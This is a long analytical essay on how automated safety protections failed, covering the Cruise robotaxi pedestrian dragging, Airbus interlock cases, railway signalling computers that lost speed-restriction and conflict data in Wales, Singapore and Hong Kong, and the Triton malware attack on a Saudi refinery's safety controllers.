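The car had several chances to avoid the pedestrian. It tracked her as she crossed its lane, and accelerated because its software predicted she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. Nearly 5 seconds before the impact, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for that possibility. When she re-entered the car's lane, she was 21.5 feet ahead, and immediate braking would still have prevented any contact. The car sent its first braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

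The car then began a protective routine. Self-driving cars are designed to reach a "minimal risk condition" after a problem, which means a stable stop, preferably out of the way of traffic. Cruise's car could either make an emergency stop where it was or pull over to the side of the road. According to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the car pulled over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop because it had classified the collision as a side impact.

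| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Software records a side impact, although the front bumper hit the woman |
| 0.2 | Left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | Car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | Car starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | Left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the car |
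| 5.8 | Software detects the wheel slip as a fault and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 | Car stops, with a wheel on at least one of her legs |

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent blamed for the car's decision to continue. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. It had been driving in the lane nearest the kerb, so pulling over would have achieved little, but a mapping error contributed to the decision to move.

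The car stopped again only because a different protective system reacted to its difficulty in moving accurately. That system did not recognise a trapped person either. Without it, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. A left-side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them.

Exponent reported no hardware or software failure. Koopman therefore looks beyond coding faults to what the system was designed to handle. He points out that the car made its emergency stop on the presumption that the object in front of it might be a person. It then lost track of the object, and one twentieth of a second after stopping it moved off without establishing where the object had gone.

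According to Cruise, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two reports to NHTSA. It included the dragging in the third and recalled 950 vehicles at the same time. The state's Public Utilities Commission ordered the company to explain itself, and a filing by Cruise (2024) mentions a settlement offer made that January. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating.

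The technical account therefore depends heavily on firms that Cruise paid. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and GM, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light. This makes the admissions in the reports more credible than the rest. Exponent conceded that an alert human driver would have known there had been some impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

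### Conditions that stand in for other conditions

All three protections can be written in the form "allow X only if A and B", though Airbus and Cruise may not have written them that way. The computers could not observe A or B directly, so they inferred each from a proxy, something they could measure. The Cruise rule in the table is a reconstruction from the errors Exponent reported.

| Case | Rule | Proxy | How the proxy failed |
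|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | Allow spoilers and reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground | Load on both shock absorbers, or (for the spoilers) turning wheels on both sides | The aircraft landed fast and banked, on a wet runway |
| Qantas 72 | Let the nose stay where it is only if the angle of attack is safe | Filtered average of two values | A spike arrived as the filter's stored value expired |
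| Cruise | Let the car move after a collision only if the impact was to its side and it is not yet out of the way | Objects tracked just before the impact, and a map | The sensors lost the woman, and the map was wrong |

The Warsaw sensors correctly registered that the left shock absorber was uncompressed. The error was to infer from this that the aircraft had not landed, so more reliable switches would have made no difference. On the A330, however, the data was false.

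Requiring two signals instead of one makes a dangerous permission less likely but a wrongful refusal more likely. Suppose each landing gear's sensor independently misses 1 in 1,000 landings and falsely indicates a landing on 1 in 1,000 flights. If both signals are required, the system gives permission in the air on only 1 flight in 1,000,000 (0.001 × 0.001), but refuses it on the ground in about 1 landing in 500 (1 − 0.999² ≈ 0.002). If either signal is enough, the two rates are reversed.

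The designers of the A320 combined the two approaches by adding wheel speed as a second condition that could allow the spoilers to deploy. A second condition helps only if it can be met when the first is not. In Warsaw both conditions depended on the left wheels pressing firmly on the runway, so the lack of firm contact prevented both from being met. This was a common-cause failure, even though every component was in working order.

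A proxy may also fail in the same circumstances that make the action urgent. A fast landing most needs early braking, but it also leaves more lift on the wings, which delays the signal from the shock absorbers. Cruise's collision software relied on what the sensors had tracked just before the impact. But the car's body blocks its laser sensors' view of the area closest to it, where a person is in the most danger if the car moves.

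### Would a manual override have helped?

The Warsaw commission found that the crew could not override the logic that locked the spoilers and thrust reversers. It recommended that Airbus study an emergency way to deploy them regardless of that logic.

Between the moment the left shock absorber compressed and the end of the runway, the aircraft slowed from 79.2 to 37.0 metres per second over 1,275 metres. Its average deceleration over that distance was

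(79.2² − 37.0²) ÷ (2 × 1,275) ≈ 1.92 m/s².

If the aircraft had slowed at the same rate from its first contact with the runway, at 87.5 metres per second, it would have needed about 1,990 metres to stop, and it had 2,030 metres left. But a crew would have used an override only after noticing that something was wrong. If the override had taken effect when the pilot selected full reverse thrust, 4 seconds after the first contact, the aircraft would still have left the runway, at about 49 knots instead of 72. It would probably still have hit the embankment, but less violently.

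The estimate assumes that the spoilers and brakes would have worked as well in the first seconds as they did later, when more weight was on the wheels. It also leaves out the risk that a pilot might use an override while the aircraft is still flying. At Warsaw, the jolt from the right landing gear gave the crew the impression that both sides were down. Using an override then would have done little harm, because the aircraft was already so close to the ground. After a bounce that left an aircraft several metres up, the same impression could lead a crew to deploy the spoilers and lose the lift keeping it in the air.

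By switching off the anti-skid and nose-wheel steering system, the crew could use the wheel brakes without waiting for the wheels to spin up. But they would have had to think of the switch within a few seconds of touching down, and they would have lost the protection against braked wheels locking on a flooded runway.

On Qantas 72, no override could have stopped the pitch-down in time, because the command lasted less than 2 seconds and people had already hit the ceiling by the time it ended. But the faulty unit began sending spikes two minutes before the first pitch-down and continued until someone shut it down. Disconnecting it in those two minutes might have prevented both pitch-downs. To do that, the crew would have had to identify the unit among a flood of warnings, most of them spurious, and nobody had told them that this fault could move the aircraft. Airbus issued a procedure for it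 after the accident. Such a procedure leaves the aircraft with less redundancy for the rest of the flight, and the loss is greater if a hurried crew disconnects a healthy unit.

The case for human control is strongest for the Cruise car, because a car can safely stay stopped, unlike an aircraft in flight. The car needed a rule that kept it stopped after a collision until a person had checked, and that person would not have had to react faster than the software. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without at least an approval from the remote staff. They received video of the woman on the bonnet and could hear the bumps, but the car was already pulling over when they connected, within 5 seconds.

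Waiting would have blocked traffic, and Cruise was already under pressure because its cars had repeatedly stalled in San Francisco's streets and obstructed emergency crews. Koopman suggests this may have encouraged the design, but he still considers a brief wait justified. When a car has just hit something it could not identify, the delay to other drivers has to be weighed against the risk of crushing someone.

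A remote check can fail if the person making it misjudges what they see. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, Cruise first graded the crash as minor because its remote staff had described it as a "minor collision", although they had seen the woman on the bonnet. Koopman calls the grading unexplained. He also argues that a safety driver inside the car would have noticed the woman and prevented the dragging. He is probably right, even about a driver as inattentive as the operator in Tempe, because people are more likely to pay attention after feeling an impact than during an uneventful drive.

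Someone can also misuse any override to bypass a protection on an ordinary day, as the supervisor at the Sterigenics plant did with his password. Requiring a person's approval before a stopped car moves carries less of this risk than giving a crew a switch that releases reverse thrust, because the car stays where it is unless someone approves the movement.

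## Railway signalling computers that lost safety data

Signalling computers on three railways lost the record of a danger and let trains run as if it did not exist, whereas the protections in Warsaw, on Qantas 72 and in San Francisco acted on false or misleading information. In October 2017, a restart on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales erased seven speed restrictions, and a train passed one of them at more than twice the permitted speed. The following month in Singapore, the protected zone around a faulty train disappeared, and another train hit the faulty one. In March 2019, during a test in Hong Kong, a standby computer took over without the data that keeps trains off conflicting routes, and two trains collided. Nobody died in any of the three railway events.

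### Safety rules held as data

Railways have traditionally divided track into fixed sections and allowed only one train at a time into each. Lineside signals show drivers whether they may proceed, and signs mark temporary speed limits. Newer systems store this information in computers and send it to the trains.

The Cambrian lines use the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS). A computer called the radio block centre sends each train a movement authority, which is permission to travel over a particular stretch of track, and the speed limits for that stretch. A screen in the cab shows the driver the maximum speed, and equipment on the train enforces it. The lines have no lineside signals and no signs for temporary speed restrictions.

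The metros in Singapore and Hong Kong were installing communications-based train control (CBTC). Each train radios its position and speed to a computer, which works out how close the next train may safely come. The protected zone, or "bubble", around each train moves with it, so trains can run closer together than fixed sections of track allow.

In both systems the safety interlock is a calculation on stored records. The computer lets a train proceed unless its records contain a reason to stop or slow it. Some records, such as the track layout, stay the same for years, but others, such as a temporary speed restriction or the position of a faulty train, change daily or by the minute. The system has to preserve these changing records whenever a computer restarts or hands over to another.

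### The Cambrian Coast line: seven missing speed restrictions

This account of the Welsh incident follows *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), the investigation report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB).

Just after 23:00 on 19 October 2017, a train at Machynlleth station requested a stretch of track it had already given up, which the system had since assigned to another train. The radio block centre responded to the conflict by restarting, as its programmers intended. During the restart, it issued no movement authorities to the three trains in the area. Such restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year.

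The restart also cleared the temporary speed restrictions from the computer's memory, and the separate server that should have reloaded them did not. Before trains could run again, the signallers had to compare the restrictions on their screen with a printed list and click a button to unlock the radio block centre. The screen wrongly showed all seven restrictions as applied, and the button was active. Service resumed at about 23:19 without the restrictions.

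Three trains ran over the affected line the next morning without any report of a problem. At about 10:02 a fourth, the 08:52 from Machynlleth to Pwllheli, passed through a 30 km/h speed restriction near Barmouth at about 80 km/h. Its driver then reported a fault with his display, and a technician found that no train was receiving the restrictions.

All seven restrictions slowed trains near level crossings so that people could see a train coming early enough to cross safely. A crossing that gives 20 seconds' warning of a train at 30 km/h gives only 7.5 seconds at 80 km/h.

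The drivers were a possible backup, because railway rules required them to read about temporary restrictions in a weekly notice and report any missing from their display. Elsewhere in Britain, drivers also pass warning signs, and magnets in the track trigger a sound in the cab. On the Cambrian lines, the cab display and automatic speed control had replaced these reminders. RAIB noted that staff rely so heavily on the display that it may override what they remember from the notice.

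Network Rail, which owns the line, had imposed the restrictions between 2014 and 2016, although temporary restrictions normally last no more than six months. It planned to close or upgrade the crossings instead of permanently lowering the speed limit. The radio block centre stored permanent limits in memory that survives a restart, so a permanent limit would still have been in force that morning.

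### One stopped program behind the upload and the display

Ansaldo STS, now part of Hitachi, supplied GEST, the server that should have reloaded the restrictions. Its software consisted of several smaller programs, called threads, that ran side by side. One exchanged messages with the radio block centre and another with the signallers' terminal. A third, the Operation thread, passed new restrictions to the radio block centre, compared the restrictions stored there with those the signallers had entered, and sent the result to their screen.

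RAIB considers the following sequence the probable one:

1. Some time after the previous restart, on 27 September, an entry in the server's database became corrupted. The database held each restriction in two forms, one for the signallers and one for the radio block centre, under the same identity code. In the corrupted entry the two codes no longer matched.
2. The active server reset and its standby took over. The standby regularly copied the active server's database, so it had copied the corrupted entry too. When the Operation thread read the database and could not match the codes, it stopped.
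3. Nothing visible changed. The radio block centre still had the restrictions in memory and kept sending them to trains. The other two threads kept exchanging messages every half second, so the alarms that monitored those links did not sound. No alarm monitored the Operation thread.
4. On 19 October the radio block centre restarted and lost its temporary restrictions. The stopped thread sent no replacements, and the radio block centre operated as if there were none to apply.
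5. The Operation thread was supposed to update the signallers' terminal only when something changed. The terminal received no update, so it kept displaying the data from before the restart, with a green flag beside each restriction.

Two clues could have revealed the failure. After a normal restart, the flags reappeared one at a time as the server verified each restriction. If the thread had stopped, they all reappeared at once, already green, but nobody had asked the signallers to watch for this. When the thread failed, an "unknown exception" message would also have appeared briefly on a screen in an equipment room where nobody normally works. The user manual did not mention such messages.

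The database corruption remains unproven because staff deleted the database and overwrote the event logs while restoring service, but the recovery work supports that explanation. One server showed the "unknown exception" message after loading a copy of the suspect database, and the other restarted successfully once staff had cleared its copy. There is stronger evidence that the Operation thread stopped. Engineers reproduced the conditions found at Machynlleth by stopping the thread on a replica of the system, and no other failure they tested produced the same conditions.

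### Why the SIL 4 claim failed

European rules required the system to meet SIL 4, the strictest safety grade, with no exception for temporary speed restrictions. The tolerable rate of dangerous failures was about one per billion hours, or one every 114,000 years. Ansaldo had designed GEST only to SIL 2 and relied on the signallers' check to provide the remaining protection.

SIL 4 is a hundred times stricter than SIL 2, so the signallers had to catch roughly 99 of every 100 failed uploads. That is far better than HSE's figure of 1 miss in 10 for operators, though comparing seven items with a printed list is simpler than responding to a process alarm. Signallers can also check only what the screen shows. If 2% of failed uploads also froze the display, even a perfect signaller would miss 2 in 100, twice the number allowed.

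The claim therefore depended on the display being independent of the upload, but the Operation thread handled both. When the thread stopped, the signallers compared their printed list with old data and found no differences. RAIB concluded that the system had not achieved its intended safety level. Either a separate path for the display data or an alarm on the Operation thread would have prevented the incident.

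### How the fault got through the reviews

Ansaldo's engineers knew that the signallers' check was essential, but they never wrote down the condition that made it valid. The requirements stated that the terminal must continually show the restrictions in force, but not that this information must reach the terminal by a different route from the one used to apply the restrictions. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements and a team in Spain wrote the code. RAIB thinks the Spanish team probably did not know that two routes were necessary.

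The gap carried over into later checks. The hazard analysis identified the risk that the display might be wrong and required it always to agree with the radio block centre, but the test meant to confirm this did not include the kind of software failure that occurred.

The safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, relied on a parallel project in which Ansaldo was adapting GEST for a French high-speed line between Paris and the Strasbourg area. Ansaldo's safety report for the Cambrian lines stated that the French version met its safety requirements, but did not mention that the French design was unfinished.

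On the French line, track maintenance staff operated the GEST terminals from a different place, so the signallers would have had to ask them to check the restrictions after every restart. To avoid this inconvenience, engineers then moved the restrictions into memory that survives a restart. The change also removed the danger that later appeared in Wales. Ansaldo could have made the same change on the Cambrian lines but thought the signallers' check made it unnecessary.

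Two outside reviews missed the problem. Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent safety assessor, raised its most serious category of objection because it had seen no full independent assessment of the French version. Ansaldo replied that its French client had not required a safety case for the product, and supplied the client's review of the wider system instead. The assessor accepted this and closed its objection before the French line opened. Network Rail reviewed and countersigned the safety report, but RAIB judged that the company probably lacked the experience to examine the detailed requirements rigorously.

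RAIB believed that a full safety case for GEST itself would probably have exposed the fault. It did not try to establish exactly how Ansaldo had overlooked the fault, because the companies' procedures had changed so much since then that it expected to learn little more.

### What became of the recommendations

After the incident, signallers had to re-enter every restriction by hand each time the system restarted, and a test train had to confirm the restrictions before normal service resumed. The control centre later replaced this procedure with a second restart and an independent check using a data logger. Maintenance staff also checked daily that trains were receiving the restrictions.

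RAIB made five recommendations in December 2019. The most direct was that Hitachi provide a technical solution that met SIL 4. A letter from the rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, reported that the radio block centre now keeps temporary restrictions in memory that survives a restart (Stewart, 2024, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*). This is essentially the French fix. According to the letter, Network Rail had used the new system since May 2022, more than four years after the incident, and tests had shown that the 2017 failure could no longer occur.

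Another recommendation was for Network Rail to define its own duties when it buys safety-critical software, and this led to a new industry standard, RIS 0745. In response to a third, on learning from software failures, the industry published a library of case studies, mostly from outside the railways. The regulator closed that recommendation and the one on the technical solution. The remaining two were for Hitachi to review how it designs and checks such software, and for Network Rail to preserve data after future failures.

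Stewart acknowledges that testing cannot guarantee that software works in every situation. The new SIL 4 claim therefore rests on evidence that the developers followed the European standards. The original project was supposed to follow earlier editions of those standards, but the new claim is more credible because it no longer depends on a person noticing a failed upload after each restart.

### Joo Koon: a protected zone that disappeared

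On the morning of 15 November 2017, a train carrying 517 passengers hit the back of a stationary train at Joo Koon station in Singapore. *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (Khaw, 2018) reports that 37 people were injured, including four staff. Khaw blamed software that could not handle a particular combination of failures, which had arisen because the line was using two signalling systems at once. The new CBTC system controlled trains on an extension at the western end, and the old system controlled the rest.

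*CBTC Implementation Part 2*, an article on the enthusiast site Land Transport Guru, gives the most detailed sequence of events. It draws on the official investigation, and the minister's statements support its outline. According to the article, the first train lost four protections one after another.

| Protection for the first train | What removed it |
|---|---|
| CBTC bubble based on the train's own radio reports | An equipment fault on the train as it left the depot |
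| Substitute bubble for a train that cannot communicate | A set of points, the movable rails at a junction, not yet fully modified for the new system |
| Fixed sections of the old signalling | The switch to the new system at Pioneer station |
| Closure of the track at Joo Koon while the platform doors were open | The driver closing the doors after the passengers had left |

The second protection failed because the new system ran only in the background on the older part of the line, to collect data. It could not read the position of the unmodified points there and registered them as permanently "moving". In background mode the software had no rule for this, so it did not carry the substitute bubble across the points. Thales, the supplier, found in tests that the software would have handled the same situation correctly if it had been controlling trains.

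The old signalling kept the train safe for most of its journey across the city and back. On 14 November, the day before, Thales had connected the background and active parts of the new system for the first time. If the two parts had still been separate, the active part would have created a new bubble around the train at Pioneer, and the missing one would not have mattered.

At Pioneer, the driver found that his train could move only in a restricted manual mode, and the control centre decided to take it out of service at Joo Koon. The following train stopped 36 metres behind it (The Straits Times, 2017). When the first driver closed the platform doors, the second train accelerated automatically. It hit the first about 10 seconds later at roughly 16 km/h. The second train still had an automatic speed limit of 18 km/h, which kept the impact from being worse.

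Gerald Giam, an opposition politician, counted 49 stations that the first train had passed without its bubble. In *LTA’s explanation raises more questions than answers*, he asked why losing the bubble had neither stopped the train nor, apparently, alerted the control centre. Part of the answer is that drivers on the older part of the line could not see the new system's instruments. In *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*, Khaw (2018) said that neither the drivers nor the control centre knew that a bubble could be deactivated. If they had known, he said, the second driver could have switched to manual control or pressed the emergency stop button. The train's logs indicate that the second driver could not apply the emergency brakes in time.

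Singapore's Land Transport Authority cleared the operator of blame in *Financial penalties imposed on SMRT for two rail incidents*. Thales modified the points the day after the collision and undertook to change the software so that a bubble would always carry across points. The authorities also split the line until the new system covered all of it, so that no train had to switch between the two systems.

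### Tsuen Wan: a standby computer without the conflict data

On 18 March 2019, Hong Kong's metro operator, MTR, was testing a new communications-based train control (CBTC) system on its Tsuen Wan line. At 2:44 a.m., a train entering Central station at 19 km/h hit another that was leaving at 31 km/h over the same crossover, which connects the line's two tracks. The collision damaged three cars of the departing train and partly derailed the other. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day. Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD) investigated with three independent experts or firms and published the *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019).

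Three computers could control the area around Central. The first was normally in charge, and the second kept a constantly updated copy of its data. The third was a "warm" standby that received only part of the data. The test simulated the failure of the first two computers, with 34 trains running as they would at a busy time.

The designers had withheld some data from the third computer because, if bad data brought down the first two, a complete copy would bring down the third as well. One of the six kinds of data they withheld concerned conflict zones, places such as crossovers where only one train may be at a time. When it took over, the third computer was supposed to rebuild this information from its own stored list of zones and live data from trackside equipment.

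Because of a programming error introduced in July 2017, the routine for combining them never ran. The third computer therefore had no conflict zone for the crossover at Central, and the system allowed both trains onto the crossover. The driver of the arriving train pressed the emergency stop button too late to prevent the collision. When investigators later ran the same software in simulators, it allowed the same collision.

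The specification was at fault as well as the code. The design documents listed data that the third computer would not receive, but the list left out the conflict zones, so the people checking the software had no written requirement to test it against. Neither the factory tests nor the earlier tests on the line had fully simulated conflicting routes after a switch to the third computer.

MTR's independent safety assessor had been warning about the system since October 2018. In February 2019, and again on 5 March, it said it did not believe the system fully complied with international standards and that the likelihood of unsafe incidents was unacceptably high. MTR postponed the opening by six months but continued the exercises. The assessor was responsible for judging whether the line was safe for passengers, but not whether it was safe to test. TPD System Asia, a consultancy that EMSD hired,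 found that people had misread a slide presentation as authorisation for the exercises.

Heeding the warnings might not have exposed the error. Roderick Smith, one of the experts, noted that nobody had clearly told the project to stop testing until new software was ready. The contractor planned to release a new version in May 2019, but this error was not among its planned corrections. EMSD thought there was a slight chance that the contractor would have found it anyway, but the experts saw no evidence for this.

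MTR's inquiry blamed errors by Thales, one of the two companies in the contracting venture, Tsang reported in the South China Morning Post. EMSD agreed about the programming error but also told MTR not to rely too heavily on its contractor.

### When missing data counts as permission

Thales was involved in both collisions, but soon after the Hong Kong crash Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA) called the causes "completely different". LTA's *Causes for Joo Koon station, Hong Kong MTR incidents different* attributes the earlier collision, at Joo Koon, to the interface between the old and new signalling. The faults themselves were completely different, and correcting one would not have corrected the other. However, the collisions were similar in what the computers did without the safety data.

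| | Cambrian Coast | Joo Koon | Tsuen Wan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing record | Seven speed restrictions | Bubble around a faulty train | Conflict zone at a crossover |
| Event that exposed the trains | Computer restart | Crossing unmodified points, then switching between signalling systems | Switch to a standby computer |
| Result | Normal speed allowed | Track ahead treated as clear | Both trains allowed onto the crossover |

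In each case the software treated a missing record as if there were no hazard. A power press applies its brake when it loses power, but a list of restrictions does not default to a safe state in this way. When the list is empty, trains run at full speed, unless the designers make the computer distinguish an empty list from one that never arrived.

HS1, the high-speed line between London and the Channel Tunnel, is designed to fall back to a safe state, according to its operator. In a response reproduced by Stewart, the operator described the system to show that the Cambrian failure could not happen there. It said that the trackside computers store the temporary restrictions. If the central control system restarts, it reads the restrictions back from those computers, so the signallers' screen shows what is actually in force. If a trackside computer restarts, it automatically applies all the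 remote protections in its area. Staff can also set a restriction with a physical switch and padlock it, and the setting remains in place if power is lost.

Backup computers don't prevent the loss of safety data by themselves. On the Cambrian lines, the standby server copied everything, including the corrupted entry. In Hong Kong, the standby copied less to avoid spreading corrupted data, but then failed to rebuild the rest. Designers have to choose between copying data that may be bad and rebuilding it with a routine that may not work. In both cases, the computer taking over needs to verify that its records are complete before it lets trains move.

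Alarms would help too. Simon French, RAIB's chief inspector, wrote that "digital railways need to detect when they have failed and report this". But an alarm has to monitor the part that fails. On the Cambrian lines, the links on either side of the stopped thread had alarms, but both links were working, so neither alarm went off.

Trains, unlike aircraft, can usually stop safely while someone checks the data. The Cambrian trains had no authority to move during the restart, and the second train at Joo Koon was stationary 36 metres from the first. The danger arose when the signalling system allowed them to move again. A check at that moment delays trains, which matters more on a crowded metro than on a rural line in Wales. MTR had requested the third computer in order to meet its strict targets for keeping trains running. After the collision, it agreed to review the standby design, either developing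 it in stages or adopting a suitable alternative from the contractor.

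## Malware that reprogrammed a plant's safety system: Triton 2017

On the evening of 4 August 2017, safety controllers shut down part of Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, although control room staff could see nothing wrong. Intruders had reached the controllers through the company's computer network and were altering their software with malware now known as Triton, Trisis or HatMan. The attempt to subvert the protection system was deliberate, unlike the accidental loss of safety data in the railway computers in Wales, Singapore and Hong Kong. It failed because the controllers detected a mismatch in their own programs and triggered the shutdown.

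The public account comes from security companies, prosecutors and journalists. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), written for the US research organisation MITRE, says that nobody has confidently identified the victim. But E&E News, which obtained unpublished documents for a 2019 investigation, names Petro Rabigh. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), which compiles the public reports, also names Petro Rabigh.

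### A separate system for stopping the plant

A safety instrumented system is separate equipment that shuts a process down when a reading passes a limit, for example by stopping a rotating machine or cutting off the flow or heating of a gas. At Petro Rabigh, the system's controllers came from Schneider Electric's Triconex range and acted without waiting for human approval. They protected burners and sulphur-recovery equipment, where a failure could cause an explosion or release toxic hydrogen sulphide.

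Engineers keep a plant's safety system separate from its control system because the control system may be what has failed. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, explains that safety controllers usually connect to equipment that can prevent normal control from continuing. Otherwise the control system could keep making the danger worse. Separation also limits what an intruder can do. Someone who takes over the control system can push the process past its limits, but an independent safety system will still shut it down.

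Many plants put their control and safety systems on one network. This saves wiring and lets operators see safety sensor readings on their ordinary screens, but Dragos warns that anyone who breaks into the control network can attack the safety controllers directly. In a stricter design, a firewall lets safety data out but blocks incoming programming commands. Engineers then have to go to a particular workstation to change a safety program, but such changes should be rare.

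### Two shutdowns in one summer

| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| By May | Intruders enter the company's business network |
| Late May | They gain access to a workstation used to program the safety controllers |
| 2 June | An early version of the malware causes one controller to shut down; the refinery stops for 7 days |
| June and July | The intruders remain in the network and keep running their programs |
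| 4 August, 7:43 p.m. | Six controllers begin a safety shutdown |
| 14 August | The company announces that the outage is over |

The dates given here are from Idaho National Laboratory. Julian Gutmanis, a security specialist who responded to the August shutdown, said the first shutdown happened on a Saturday evening, but the laboratory's date for it, 2 June, was a Friday.

After the August shutdown, investigators found unusual traffic from the business network to workstations in the plant. They also found the malware, because the intruders had grown complacent and left their tools on an engineering workstation, Gutmanis said in CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019). At first nobody could rule out that an employee was responsible.

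Idaho National Laboratory estimates that the August shutdown lost the company about $938,000 in revenue. The company sells more than $9 billion a year, an average of more than $1 million an hour, so the estimate is probably too low, even if only part of the complex stopped.

### How a mismatch stopped the plant

Each Triconex controller has three processors that run the same program. They vote on the outputs every cycle, and the controller takes a processor out of service if it disagrees with the other two. If each processor independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the wrong output, two or more would be wrong together about 3 times in a million (3 × 0.001²).

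That arithmetic does not apply to an attacker who puts the same altered program into all three processors. The processors then produce three matching votes for the wrong action, which is a common-cause failure.

The controllers at Petro Rabigh also compared the copies of the program held in their redundant processors, and on 4 August the copies failed this check. Some controllers then entered a "failed safe state", which shut down the process, according to the first report by FireEye, the security company that the plant later hired (quoted in CircleID, 2017). The intruders apparently caused the mismatch by mistake. *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), an FBI notice to industry, attributes the anomaly that the controllers detected to bugs in the malware.

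The comparison could detect only differences between copies that should have been identical, so malware that made the same change cleanly in every processor might have passed it. Gutmanis said that the plant "got lucky". Jeffries and colleagues note that researchers have since shown in test environments that the malware can do what its makers intended.

The designers still deserve credit for making the controller stop the process when a mismatch meant it could not verify its own program. Letting it carry on and raise an alarm would have kept the refinery producing. On the Cambrian Coast line, by contrast, the server's software stopped working when it found two identity codes that did not match, and the trains kept running without their speed restrictions.

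### The firewall, the key and the first shutdown

Investigators and outside experts named three weaknesses that let the intruders get as far as they did.

Gutmanis said the plant had a secure design on paper, but a badly configured firewall let the intruders cross between the business and plant networks. Jeffries and colleagues add that the plant had not properly separated its safety network. In *Saudi Arabia Cyber Attacks*, a 2018 message to a mailing list on system safety, Mostia criticised the use of the same engineering terminals for control and safety as a lack of independence. Phil Neray of the security company CyberX said that neither the business network's staff nor the plant network's staff was clearly responsible for making sure the protections worked, according to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019).

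Each controller had a physical key switch, which a network intruder cannot turn. In the "run" position, the controller accepts no changes to its program, so the switch is itself an interlock. Engineers are supposed to select "program" only while making a change, but at Petro Rabigh some of the switches stayed in that position during normal operation.

Some of the plant's controllers were in program mode and others were not. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, which summarises later US charges, says that the intruders discovered this and installed their malware on the ones in program mode. E&E News also reports that they could overwrite only those. Turning the key out of program mode would therefore probably have stopped this attack, even with the intruders already inside the network. Dragos at first thought that the malware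 exploited no flaw in Schneider's products, but Schneider later found one in the controller's built-in software and released a corrected version in June 2018.

The third weakness was the response to the June shutdown. Engineers looked for mechanical and electronic faults but not for intruders, and the plant restarted after a week. Gutmanis called this investigation insufficient and said it gave the intruders another two months. He said Schneider had blamed a mechanical failure and not dealt with the other warning signs.

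Schneider disputes this. It told Dark Reading that its staff were not on site in June, and that the plant had removed the processors and sent them to a laboratory in California. Disconnecting the power had cleared their memory, so the laboratory could only test the hardware. The hardware worked, and Schneider sent the processors back. But E&E News reports that Schneider's specialists did run tests at the plant.

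On either account, the June shutdown looked like a false activation. The process was normal and the controller turned out to be healthy, which should have prompted the engineers to ask what else could have caused the shutdown. But false activations are familiar in industry and attacks on safety controllers were unknown, so they accepted the familiar explanation. Losing the memory also destroyed the best evidence against it. Network Rail's staff made a similar mistake in Wales, where they deleted the suspect database while restoring service.

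### The institute in Moscow

Iran was an early suspect because a group linked to its government had also probed Petro Rabigh's network. But in *TRITON Attribution* (October 2018), FireEye expressed "high confidence" that a Russian state institute in Moscow, the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, had supported the intrusion. Someone had used an internet address registered to the institute to support the attack and to follow news about Triton. A person linked to the institute had apparently tested some of the intruders' other tools, and the intruders' working hours fitted Moscow's time zone.

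FireEye considered it unlikely that employees had acted without the institute's approval, but said it had no specific evidence that the institute had or had not built Triton itself. Jeffries and colleagues overstate the attribution when they cite FireEye's subsidiary Mandiant as confident that the institute had developed the malware.

On 23 October 2020 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the institute, which it described as connected to Triton, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Sanctions Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware That Targets Industrial Systems* (2020). Orrick's *OFAC sanctions Russian government research institution connected to malware* (2020) says the sanctions block the institute's property under US jurisdiction and generally bar Americans from dealing with it.

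In June 2021 a US grand jury indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, and prosecutors made the charges public on 24 March 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* lists two counts concerning damage to an energy facility, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years, and one of conspiracy to commit computer fraud. Gladkikh is presumed innocent unless convicted. Britain sanctioned the institute on the day the charges became public. Later that month the US Treasury added Gladkikh, the institute's director and his deputy to its sanctions list, according to CyberScoop's *Treasury sanctions Russian research center blamed for Trisis malware*.

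### What the intruders wanted

In December 2017 Dragos described two possible aims of an attack on a safety system. The one it considered more likely was to shut the plant down, which is fairly easy because operators will stop the plant to investigate any visible disturbance to the system. The other was to let the process become dangerous, which is much harder because it takes detailed knowledge of the plant, and other protections such as pressure-relief valves may still prevent the damage.

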